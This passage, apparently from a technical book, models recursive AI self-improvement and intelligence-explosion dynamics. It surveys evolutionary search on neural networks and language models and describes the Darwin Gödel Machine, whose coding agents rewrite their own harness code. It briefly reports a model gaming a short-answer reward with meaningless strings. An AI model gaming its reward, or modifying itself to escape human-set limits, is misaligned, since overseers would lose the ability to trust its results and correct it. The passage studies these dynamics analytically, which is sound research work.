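An improved agent can help find the next improvement, but that improvement may be harder to find. Whether a loop fades, grows steadily or explodes depends on which effect is stronger, and researchers can in principle measure both. In 2013, Yudkowsky framed this as a question about the returns on reinvesting cognitive work. He described three possible answers using his reactor analogy, where k is the number of new neutrons each neutron produces.

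If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back log(w) units. From 1,000 units of work it gets back about 6.908. If it adds those to the original 1,000, its return rises only to 6.915, and after that hardly changes. If k is slightly above one, AI labour adds to a world economy that keeps compounding, and growth gradually speeds up. If k is far above one, the result is the rapid takeoff described earlier. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could count against it. By 2026 several researchers had built models that can be tested this way.

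### The growth equation

The simplest model is

dI/dt = c·I^s

where I is capability, t is time, c is the speed of progress when I = 1, and s is the strength of the feedback minus the rate at which improvements get harder. For example, suppose that doubling an agent's capability doubles the research it does in a month, but each further unit of capability then takes 1.41 times as much research. The feedback has strength 1, because 2^1 = 2, and difficulty rises at rate 0.5, because 2^0.5 = 1.41. So s is 0.5, and progress becomes 2/1.41 = 1.41 times as fast.

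Starting from I = 1, the solution is

I(t) = [1 + (1 − s)ct]^(1/(1 − s))

except at s = 1, where it is e^(ct). With c = 0.1, it gives:

| s | Capability at t = 10 | Capability at t = 19 | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.73 | 2.19 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.69 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 0.71 |

Growth can accelerate in two senses. The amount of capability gained per month rises only if s is above 0, while the percentage growth rate rises only if s is above 1. At s = 0.5, every month adds more than the last, yet every doubling takes longer. At s = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many occur before t = 20, when the bracket in the solution, 1 − 0.05t, reaches zero. The model can be useful even if capability never becomes infinite because, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence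 Explosions* (2026), it might fit a large part of the growth before some limit takes over.

The equation also allows a numerical comparison with human research. Suppose an AI's research output doubled whenever its capability did, while difficulty rose as it did in Bloom and colleagues' data. With the 15% rise per doubling for computer chips, each doubling would take 1.15/2, or about 0.58, times as long as the last, so s would be about 1.8 and capability would diverge. With the sixfold rise for the US economy, each doubling would take three times as long as the last, so s would be about −0.6 and progress would slow.

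Economists usually write the exponent as 1 + λ − β, where λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord derives this exponent from a standard growth model once AI does the research. In that model, capability diverges if λ is greater than β.

### When a loop returns part of each gain

A loop that is too weak to explode can still add a lot. Suppose every gain leads to a further gain a fraction f as large. An initial gain of 1 then grows to

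1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

The machines whose successive gains were 10, 5 and 2.5 points have f = 0.5, so the multiplier is 2 and the total is 20. At f = 0.9 the multiplier is 10, and at f = 0.95 it is 20, so a small error in measuring f can double the forecast. The total also builds up slowly at f = 0.9, where the first ten gains make up only 65% of it. If f is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

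### Gain, difficulty and delay

Improvements can get lost before they reach the next system, and those that do reach it take time to arrive. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes both effects. In this model, the recursive gain, a, is how much a small increase in capability would raise later research productivity if all of it carried through. The closure, χ, is the fraction that survives testing, review and integration. The hardening, σ, is how much the same increase lowers the productivity of further research, because the easier improvements have gone. These combine into a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

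R = χa/σ

Above one, the effect of a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle. Below one, it dies away.

Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain survives the pipeline, leaving 3%. If the same improvement makes further progress 4% harder, R is 0.75. If better testing and integration raised the surviving share to 80%, R would rise to 1.2, even if the agents were no smarter. With constant values and no delay, the model reduces to the growth equation with s = 1 + χa − σ, so R = 1 is the same threshold as s = 1.

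More compute or staff speeds up progress in this model without changing R, because it increases the feedback and the rise in difficulty by the same factor. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop is amplifying itself. Delay doesn't change the threshold either, but it limits the speed. If R is 1.2 and improvements take half a year to lead to better research, the effect of a small improvement can double no faster than every 1.9 years, however much compute the project has.

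R can also fall. Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm has a limit and that progress gets harder as the limit approaches. In the model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is halfway to the limit, artificial superintelligence (ASI) is four-fifths of the way, and the delay is half a year. Only the recursive gain differs between the runs below.

| Recursive gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
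|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, the loop never amplifies itself, yet it still brings ASI forward by about 22 years. With a gain of 3, the loop amplifies itself only briefly, and R is back below one well before AGI. Burtsev chose the gains to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly, so none of these figures is a forecast.

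In the same model, a whole field could speed up without one project pulling ahead of the others. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Neither would amplify its gains alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### Gains that arrive in rounds

The growth equation lets gains compound at every instant, but evolutionary search has to finish one round before it can build on the results. If the case with s = 1.5 compounds only once per unit of time, capability at t = 20 is about 53, not infinite. Ord proves that in a loop like this, capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough, no matter how large the gains per round are.

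An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how each round could take less time than the last. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

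Ord doubts that real rounds can shrink that far. An agent might redesign its harness in seconds, but a better way of training a large model takes months to develop, and new chipmaking equipment can take decades. The quickest loops also change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if everything else stays the same. In one path he finds plausible, growth speeds up as machines take over from people, settles into a fast exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes sustained hyperbolic growth, which the equation gives when s is above 1, as a strong assumption.

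Growth can be runaway without becoming infinite, though. A 53-fold gain in 20 rounds, with the growth rate still rising, would be dramatic if it covered a wide range of abilities.

### Estimates for the AI industry

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to put numbers on the loop. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort;
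- how much capability rises when algorithms improve;
- how much research effort rises when capability does.

Progress can keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs only if the product is above one.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that it rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very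 likely too high.

Even taken at face value, 9% a point means the loop returns only about 0.56 of each gain, which gives a multiplier of about 2.3 by the formula above. In the long run, feedback would make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would from growth in people and compute alone, but progress would still depend on that outside growth.

This result is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the reported 9%. Research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. They also think each point of capability has recently been adding more to research than it used to, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current feedback.

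Measuring research effort with a single number also implies that enough first-year students could together match the best researcher in the field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this problem by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

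An explosion needs strong returns on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. In Tadepalli's calibration, with half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If only capability improves, the same compute has to be spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion requires both returns to be above one, and the intervals show that either could be lower. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations overall, but the share rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

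Both calculations leave out the money that better AI brings in. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds this second loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and finds that it can help offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. All these estimates concern AI companies or the wider economy. A search that edits harnesses is only a small part of either, and its s could be very different.

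### Comparing a successor with its producer

Sunehag offers a formal test that doesn't require fitting a growth curve. Write w(r) for the least work that system r needs to make an improvement of a given size. If r₁ helped produce r₂, the test asks whether

w(r₂) < w(r₁)

with the same limit on outside information for both. Alternatively, the successor can pass by making a larger improvement with the same work, provided the producer couldn't have made one that large. The producer must also have contributed to its successor, so changing some part of the producer has to change how the successor gets made. If results vary between runs, both systems have to succeed with the same probability.

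Suppose agent A scores 40 and spends 1,000 hours of computing time producing agent B, which scores 50. To pass, B must make a comparable improvement on itself, starting from 50, in fewer than 1,000 hours. The "ignition test" of AIDE², the research agent mentioned earlier, addresses a similar question in a real system.

An agent could pass the test if a comparable gain means the same number of points, but fail if it means the same percentage. Requiring B to gain another 10 points, from 50 to 60, corresponds to checking whether s is above 0. Requiring another 25%, from 50 to 62.5, corresponds to checking whether s is above 1.

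It also matters whether people or machines do the work. Suppose one improvement takes ten working weeks of a researcher's time and two weeks of computing, while the next, with better agents, takes two weeks of the researcher's time and four weeks of computing. If the two kinds of work can overlap completely, the time per improvement falls from ten weeks to four, even though computing doubles. Sunehag therefore counts human and machine work separately. Passing the test once shows only that one successor was better at making improvements than the system that produced it. Recursive improvement requires every system in a chain to pass, under the same evaluator and the same rules for counting work.

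### Choosing a scale for capability

The value of s depends on how we measure capability. Suppose an agent's benchmark score goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5% in three equally spaced tests. Its gains have shrunk from 25 points to 12.5. But the average number of tasks per failure has gone from 2 to 4 to 8, which is exponential growth, with s = 1. The logarithm of that number grows linearly, so by that measure s = 0. Similarly, Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

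Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends less on the scale used to measure it. Ord shows that if two measures always rise without limit together, either both reach infinity in finite time or neither does. But a benchmark score can't go above 100%. If tasks per failure went to infinity, the agent would have stopped failing tasks on that benchmark, but it might still be unable to do many other things.

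A single number also doesn't show which abilities are improving. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop requires only the narrow ability to improve algorithms. That ability could accelerate while others lag, perhaps for lack of good training data. An s above 1 for writing code would therefore not be enough to show a runaway.

Short runs can't determine s precisely, even on an agreed scale. Suppose an agent starts at 40% on a benchmark, and its score follows the growth equation with c = 0.1. At t = 2 it scores 48.4% if s is 0.5 and 49.4% if s is 1.5. Distinguishing these scores would take the roughly 20,000 tasks per agent mentioned earlier, even if c were known. If c is unknown, a slightly faster start can be mistaken for stronger feedback.

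A longer run helps only if s stays the same, and it may not. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts, because AI will help more with some parts of the work than with others. For example, AlphaEvolve has sped up some of the low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic. If such routines run at half their maximum efficiency, improving them can at most double their speed. A loop could accelerate while it improves those routines and slow down once they can't be improved further.

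## What evolving neural networks has shown

An evolutionary search has to find improvements before they can reinforce themselves, and it gets only one number from each trial. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how much a search can improve neural networks with so little information, starting with toy networks of a few connections and reaching language models with billions of weights by 2025.

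### How learning can guide evolution

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) set evolution a deliberately hard problem. A network has 20 possible connections, and it is useful only if each one is correctly present or absent. There are 2²⁰ ways to wire it, or about a million. A network with 19 correct connections scores the same as one with none, so selection cannot favour partial solutions and evolution can only search at random.

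Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn. Each gene puts a connection in (1), leaves it out (0), or installs a switch (?). During its life, an organism keeps trying random switch settings and stops if it finds the right wiring. Its offspring inherit its genes, including the question marks, but not the settings it found.

An organism with even one wrong 0 or 1 can never succeed. If its fixed genes are all right, its chances depend on how many switches it has. For an organism that gets 1,000 tries, they look like this:

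| Switches | Possible settings | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |

With learning, selection can accumulate correct genes gradually. An organism with 10 correct genes and 10 switches is about 20 times as likely to succeed as one with 5 correct genes and 15 switches, although neither is born with the right network. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. In the simulation, the learning population found the right wiring after far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it.

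Without learning, mating makes the problem even harder. If an organism happens to have all 20 genes right and mates with one that doesn't, their offspring will probably not inherit the full combination, so it dies out. With learning, offspring that inherit only part of the combination can still find the rest.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning speeds up evolution a great deal, but the speed-up isn't self-reinforcing. The organisms flip switches at random in every generation, and the rules for producing offspring don't change. Organisms with fewer switches learn faster, but they are no better at producing improved offspring. The pressure to improve also weakens as correct genes replace switches. Replacing one switch saves 512 tries on average when an organism has 10 switches, but only two tries when it has two. Hinton and Nowlan saw very little selection for fixing the last few connections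 genetically, because a few tries were nearly always enough to learn them.

The effect also requires an organism to recognise the right wiring when it finds it, so something must already supply a test for it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that learning helps in this way only if the search would be hard without it.

### Passing on what was learned

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms inherit the ability to learn, but each has to learn the settings for itself. Putting learned settings back into an animal's genes would be very difficult, because it would require working out which genes would grow a brain like the trained one. But in software, when the genes are the network's own weights, a program can copy the learned weights directly.

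In population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, each network trains by gradient descent with its own training settings. When a copy of a strong network replaces a weak one, the copy also keeps the strong network's settings, slightly changed. For example, if network A scores 60 with a learning rate of 0.001 and network B scores 40 with 0.01, a copy of A might replace B and continue training from 60 with a learning rate of 0.0012.

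Evolutionary search can change a network's settings during training, which a single choice at the start doesn't allow. The gains from these changes accumulate, but gradient descent still does the learning, and the rule for copying and changing settings stays the same. Because the rule ranks networks by current score, it can also favor immediate gains over long-term progress. For example, lowering the learning rate often raises a network's score at once but slows its progress later.

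### Networks that grow

In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that evolves a network's structure along with its weights. NEAT starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutations can change a weight, add a connection or insert a node into an existing connection.

Networks that grow as they evolve are hard to cross, because two parents may have different parts. NEAT numbers each new connection when it first appears and uses the numbers to line up the matching parts of two parents. A new node also tends to lower a network's score until its weights have adjusted, and ordinary selection would remove the network before then. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly with others in its species.

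In one test, networks had to balance two poles on a moving cart. NEAT tried about 3,600 networks before finding a solution when the networks received the speeds of the cart and poles, and about 33,000 when they didn't. The networks were small enough to evolve on an ordinary computer. When Stanley and Miikkulainen stopped the networks from growing, or stopped dividing them into species, the search needed several times as many trials. NEAT accumulates gains because it adds each new part to a network that already works, but its mutation rules don't improve as its networks do.

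### Evolution at the scale of deep learning

By 2017 the networks that learned to play video games from the screen had millions of weights, and many researchers assumed that evolution couldn't handle so many. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tried it at OpenAI with this update:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N)

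As before, θ is the weights, ε is the noise and σ is the size of the noise. N is the number of altered copies, Fᵢ is the score of copy i and α sets the size of the step. In the earlier braking cart example, the policy is 4 metres and the right answer is 7. With σ = 1, one copy tries 5 metres and scores 8, while another tries 3 metres and scores 6. The weighted sum is 8 × 1 + 6 × (−1) = 2, and dividing by the two copies gives 1. If α is 0.5, the policy moves to 4.5 metres, halfway to the better copy.

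This method suits large numbers of processors because each one tests its own copy and sends the others only the score. They share the random seeds in advance, so each can reconstruct the others' noise without receiving millions of weights. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, so 80 times as many cores made it about 66 times as fast.

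Salimans and colleagues also trained networks on 51 Atari games, using a billion frames and about an hour on 720 processors for each game. Evolution scored higher than the published results for A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and lower on 28. It used about three times as many frames as A3C's 320 million but about the same amount of computing, because it doesn't need the extra pass through the network that calculates gradients. On six simulated control tasks, evolution needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much data as another gradient method to reach the same level of performance.

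Evolution strategies have an advantage in long tasks with late rewards. Reinforcement learning usually explores by adding randomness to every action, so the more actions there are, the harder it is to tell which ones led to the reward. Evolution strategies add randomness once, to the weights, so a longer task doesn't make their estimate of how to improve the weights noisier in the same way.

The success depended on careful preparation, though. In some games, randomly altered networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so selection had little to compare. Salimans and colleagues changed how the networks normalised their inputs so that random alterations would produce more varied behaviour, in effect making the networks more evolvable by hand.

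Such, Madhavan and colleagues dropped the averaging in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017). Their genetic algorithm, developed at Uber, keeps the best of about 1,000 networks and copies them without crossover, making random changes to all 4 million weights. It retests the top 10 on 30 more games each and carries the best one over unchanged. It stores each network as a list of random seeds, which takes a few thousand bytes.

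With a billion frames per game, the genetic algorithm beat evolution strategies on 6 of 13 Atari games. It also beat two gradient methods, A3C and DQN, on 6 games each. It took about four hours on a desktop with 4 graphics processors and 48 cores, or one hour on 720 cores. DQN took 7 to 10 days but used 200 million frames, so the genetic algorithm was faster but needed more data. On the humanoid walking task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and did slightly worse.

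Such and colleagues also compared their genetic algorithm with random search, testing random networks with about the same number of frames and reporting the best one. The genetic algorithm scored higher on all 13 games, and significantly so on 9. But random search beat DQN on 3 games, evolution strategies on 3 and A3C on 6. On *Frostbite*, the best random network scored 3,620, compared with 797 for DQN. The network's median score in 200 new tests was 3,170, so its high score wasn't the result of one lucky game.

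Some of evolution's success on Atari may therefore be due to how common good policies are among random networks, or how badly the gradient methods of the time did on certain games. A search over self-editing agents needs the same kind of baseline. If sampling many independent edits of the first agent does as well as evolving a lineage, then building on earlier edits adds little.

In one maze, a robot earned more reward the closer it was to the goal in a straight line, and following that reward led it into dead ends. The genetic algorithm got stuck when it selected for reward, as did evolution strategies and two gradient methods with their standard ways of exploring. Novelty search, which selects for new behaviour, found the goal with a network of more than 4 million weights.

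### Why noise grows with the number of weights

A language model can have a thousand times as many weights as these game players. Only a small part of each random change to the weights points in the direction that raises the score fastest. A much larger part is perpendicular to that direction, because there are so many other directions in which the weights can change.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much of each survives in the update. They use a version of the method that first rescales the scores in each round to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On a straight slope with exact scores, the typical movements are:

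uphill = α

sideways = α · √((d − 1)/N)

where d is the number of weights. The uphill parts reinforce one another, because copies that went uphill get positive weights in the sum and copies that went downhill get negative ones. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel.

The sideways movement is 20 times the uphill movement with 4 million weights and 10,000 copies, and about 15,000 times with 7 billion weights and 30 copies. Halving this ratio takes four times as many copies, which quadruples the total computing. A round need not take longer, because parallel hardware can test all the copies at once.

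Reducing the computation needed for each copy also helps. An ordinary random change to a 4,096-by-4,096 block of weights uses about 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), multiplies two thin blocks of random numbers instead, and its simplest version needs only 8,192. This restricts each copy's change, but the changes from many copies can add up to an unrestricted update. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the shortcut adds about 0.1% to the sampling variance if the score changes linearly near the current weights. They also developed a version that tests one copy per random direction instead of two. With equal running time, it did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and was not significantly worse in any.

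Hardware alone doesn't explain how 30 copies could be enough for 7 billion weights. The main reason is that sideways movement does no harm if the score stays the same in those directions. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the expected gain from one step is roughly

αs − α²C/(2N)

where s is the usable slope, after allowing for noise in the scores, and C is the curvature added up over all directions. Flat directions add nothing to C.

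If s = 1, α = 0.01, and 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 while the rest are flat, the first term is 0.01 regardless of the number of copies. With 3 copies the loss is 0.017, so the step makes the model worse. With 30 copies the loss falls to 0.0017 and the step improves the model. With 300 it falls to 0.00017, which hardly improves the result further. If all 7 billion directions were equally curved, the loss with 30 copies would be almost 12,000, against a gain of 0.01. The number of curved directions, or effective dimension, can therefore matter far more than the number of weights.

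Pretrained language models seem to have a low effective dimension for many tasks. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks with only 13 parameters changed. It also argues that pretraining brings a model's weights close to those of many good specialists. That helps evolution, but it means much of the learning happens through gradient descent before evolution starts.

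### Better parents from worse copies

In experiments with 7-billion-weight models, Dailey and colleagues found that the parent could keep improving even when every altered copy was worse than the parent. For example, a parent scores 50, and two copies the same distance away in opposite directions score 42 and 40. The difference between the copies' scores shows in which direction a small step would improve the parent. If the slope and curvature are constant, a step one-thirtieth as long towards the first copy raises the parent's score to about 50.02, because the shorter step cuts the gain from the slope by a factor of 30 but the loss from curvature by a factor of 900.

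Dailey and colleagues tuned models on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game. In each round, they tested 30 copies of a parent model, each with slightly changed weights. Early in training, many copies beat the parent. Later almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. Smaller changes to the weights produced more copies that beat the parent, but progress was slower because noise in the scores hid the differences between copies. Moving the parent a short step towards only the best copy also worked, but less well than using a weighted average of the copies.

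This fits the idea that easy improvements come first, but it also shows that a search can keep improving after lucky mutations run out. Searches that rewrite code can't use the method directly because there is no sensible way to average 30 versions of a Python file, so they usually have to find a version that is actually better.

### Evolution against reinforcement learning

Qiu, Gan and colleagues' 2025 study showed that evolution strategies could tune billions of weights, and compared this approach with reinforcement learning. The main task was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The strongest reinforcement learning method in the comparison was GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely.

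Across seven models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, evolution raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 points for GRPO. Every method processed the same number of training examples. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution run but tuned GRPO separately for each model, which should have favoured GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving short answers. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. Evolution strategies reached a similar reward without this behaviour. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many models with slightly different weights, so a trick that stops working after a small change to the weights adds little to that average. This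 would be useful in a long-running loop, where exploiting the test could be mistaken for improvement, but the experiment covered only one task.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with two of the same models and found GRPO ahead in 7 of 8 cases, usually by 3 or 4 points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model and found evolution ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 rounds. These are the Countdown results, with the better of two GRPO versions for Qiu and colleagues:

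| Study | Model | GRPO | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4B | 74.5% | 78.6% |

On the Llama model, the two studies' results are nearly the same for evolution but differ for GRPO. On the smaller Qwen model, both methods did better in the second study, but GRPO's score almost quadrupled. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the scoring may explain the discrepancy. Evolution's large lead in the first study was therefore probably due in large part to GRPO's weak performance there. The finding that evolution works at all on these models has held up much better.

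Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared evolution with GRPO using the same amount of computing and found that which method did better depended on the measure. In their harder setting, they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. GRPO raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 47.7% to 52.9%, while evolution raised it to 49.9%. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the model got at least one right 78.9% of the time after evolution, compared with 78.0% after GRPO and 77.4% before training.

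The second measure may matter more for an improver, because a search that can test its proposals can succeed despite many bad ones as long as it finds a good one. However, the lead of 0.9 points is small, and a mathematics answer takes much less work to check than a new agent.

### Forgetting and other limits

Gains can't accumulate for long if each round of training damages existing abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a set of everyday sentence-completion questions. When they trained with evolution, the HellaSwag score kept falling after the Countdown score had stopped improving, and ended about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO. Evolution also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

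Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk through directions that don't affect the reward. After T rounds, the expected squared distance is

α²Td/N

With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. The distance for GRPO was 1.0.

Directions that don't affect one task can still affect others. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution and fell 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 rounds per task instead of 100, evolution reduced performance on the earlier tasks much more.

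Ba and colleagues disagree that moving the weights a long way must cause forgetting. In their experiments, evolution mostly preserved performance on other tasks, although it moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did. They could also undo most of the smaller weight changes without losing much of the gain. They blame the earlier forgetting on overfitting to a small training set. That could explain Abdi and colleagues' result, which came from 200 examples, one model and one outside test. Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the result of Hoy and colleagues, who also used 200 examples per task but saw no overfitting when they trained on each task separately. For now, it seems safest to expect some forgetting in long runs and to keep testing for it.

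Researchers also disagree about whether the basic method is sound at this scale. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searching all the weights directly is ineffective and unstable, because so little of each update points in the best direction, and that the search should cover fewer dimensions. Dailey and colleagues agree that almost all of each update is perpendicular to that direction, but they think this matters less. The successful runs with 30 copies support them, at least for tasks that the original model can partly do.

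Small populations can also fail when a task is so hard that every copy scores zero, because the update then has no difference in scores to use. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training stalls when the population is too small for the reward to separate the copies. Rescaling the scores can make this worse. With two copies, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1 unless the copies tie, so a lucky difference of one correct answer moves the model as far as a difference of a hundred.

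Evolutionary search may need fewer copies of larger models. When Ba and colleagues cut the population from 64 to 16, the final training score fell by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. If a loop could build its own larger models, later rounds might need less compute. But outside developers built the larger models in these experiments, so the search did not create this advantage itself.

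### What follows for self-reinforcing gains

The experiments establish several things about evolution as a search method:

- It can match gradient methods on some tasks, from Atari games to tuning language models, although the winner varies with the task, the measure and the quality of the rival.
- It can use scores that have no derivative or arrive only at the end of a task, provided that some candidates score differently from others.
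- It can tune billions of weights with a few dozen copies per round when the starting model is already good and few directions affect the score.
- Learning within a lifetime can guide it to solutions that it would otherwise have to guess.

They can't establish that its gains reinforce themselves:

- The improver was fixed. People chose the mutation rules and update formulas, and no evolved network changed them. AutoML-Zero, which evolves learning rules, comes closer to doing so.
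- None of the experiments gave an earlier and a later network the job of producing successors, so there was no swap test.
- The large savings in time came from extra processors and cheaper calculations that people supplied, so they don't show that one improvement made the next easier to find.

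## Agents that evolve their own code

Unlike an evolved network, a coding agent can take over part of the improver's job by reading and editing its own harness code.

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which works on a task while searching for a mathematical proof that some rewrite of its own code would raise its expected reward. The proof must account for the time the search and the rewrite take, because the machine could have used that time to earn reward. The machine makes the change once it finds a proof.

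Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. A tool for running tests, for example, might help one agent and confuse another. Their system instead makes the change and then tests the result.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool that runs commands and a tool that views or overwrites whole files. Each round then has five steps:

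1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task. It then describes one general improvement, written like a bug report.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and on the main benchmark the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
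5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The parent agent writes the patch, but o1 determines what the patch should do. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had. Its input included the hidden tests that the parent had failed, but Zhang and colleagues read the changes and found no sign of memorised answers.

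The choice of parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has. Each agent gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is its score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. For an archive of three agents, this gives:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
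|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

B is most likely to be chosen as the parent, even though A scores higher, because A already has four working children. C still has a small chance because its code may contain something that later edits can build on.

The base model, the tests, the step o1 performed, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children stayed fixed throughout.

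### What it achieved

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The score there rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the search used, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

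The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets of Polyglot tasks, so the 50 tasks weren't easier overall. The best agent's extra 7 points on them probably came from selection, which favours agents that happen to do well on the tasks used to choose them. The SWE-bench score may be too high for the same reason.

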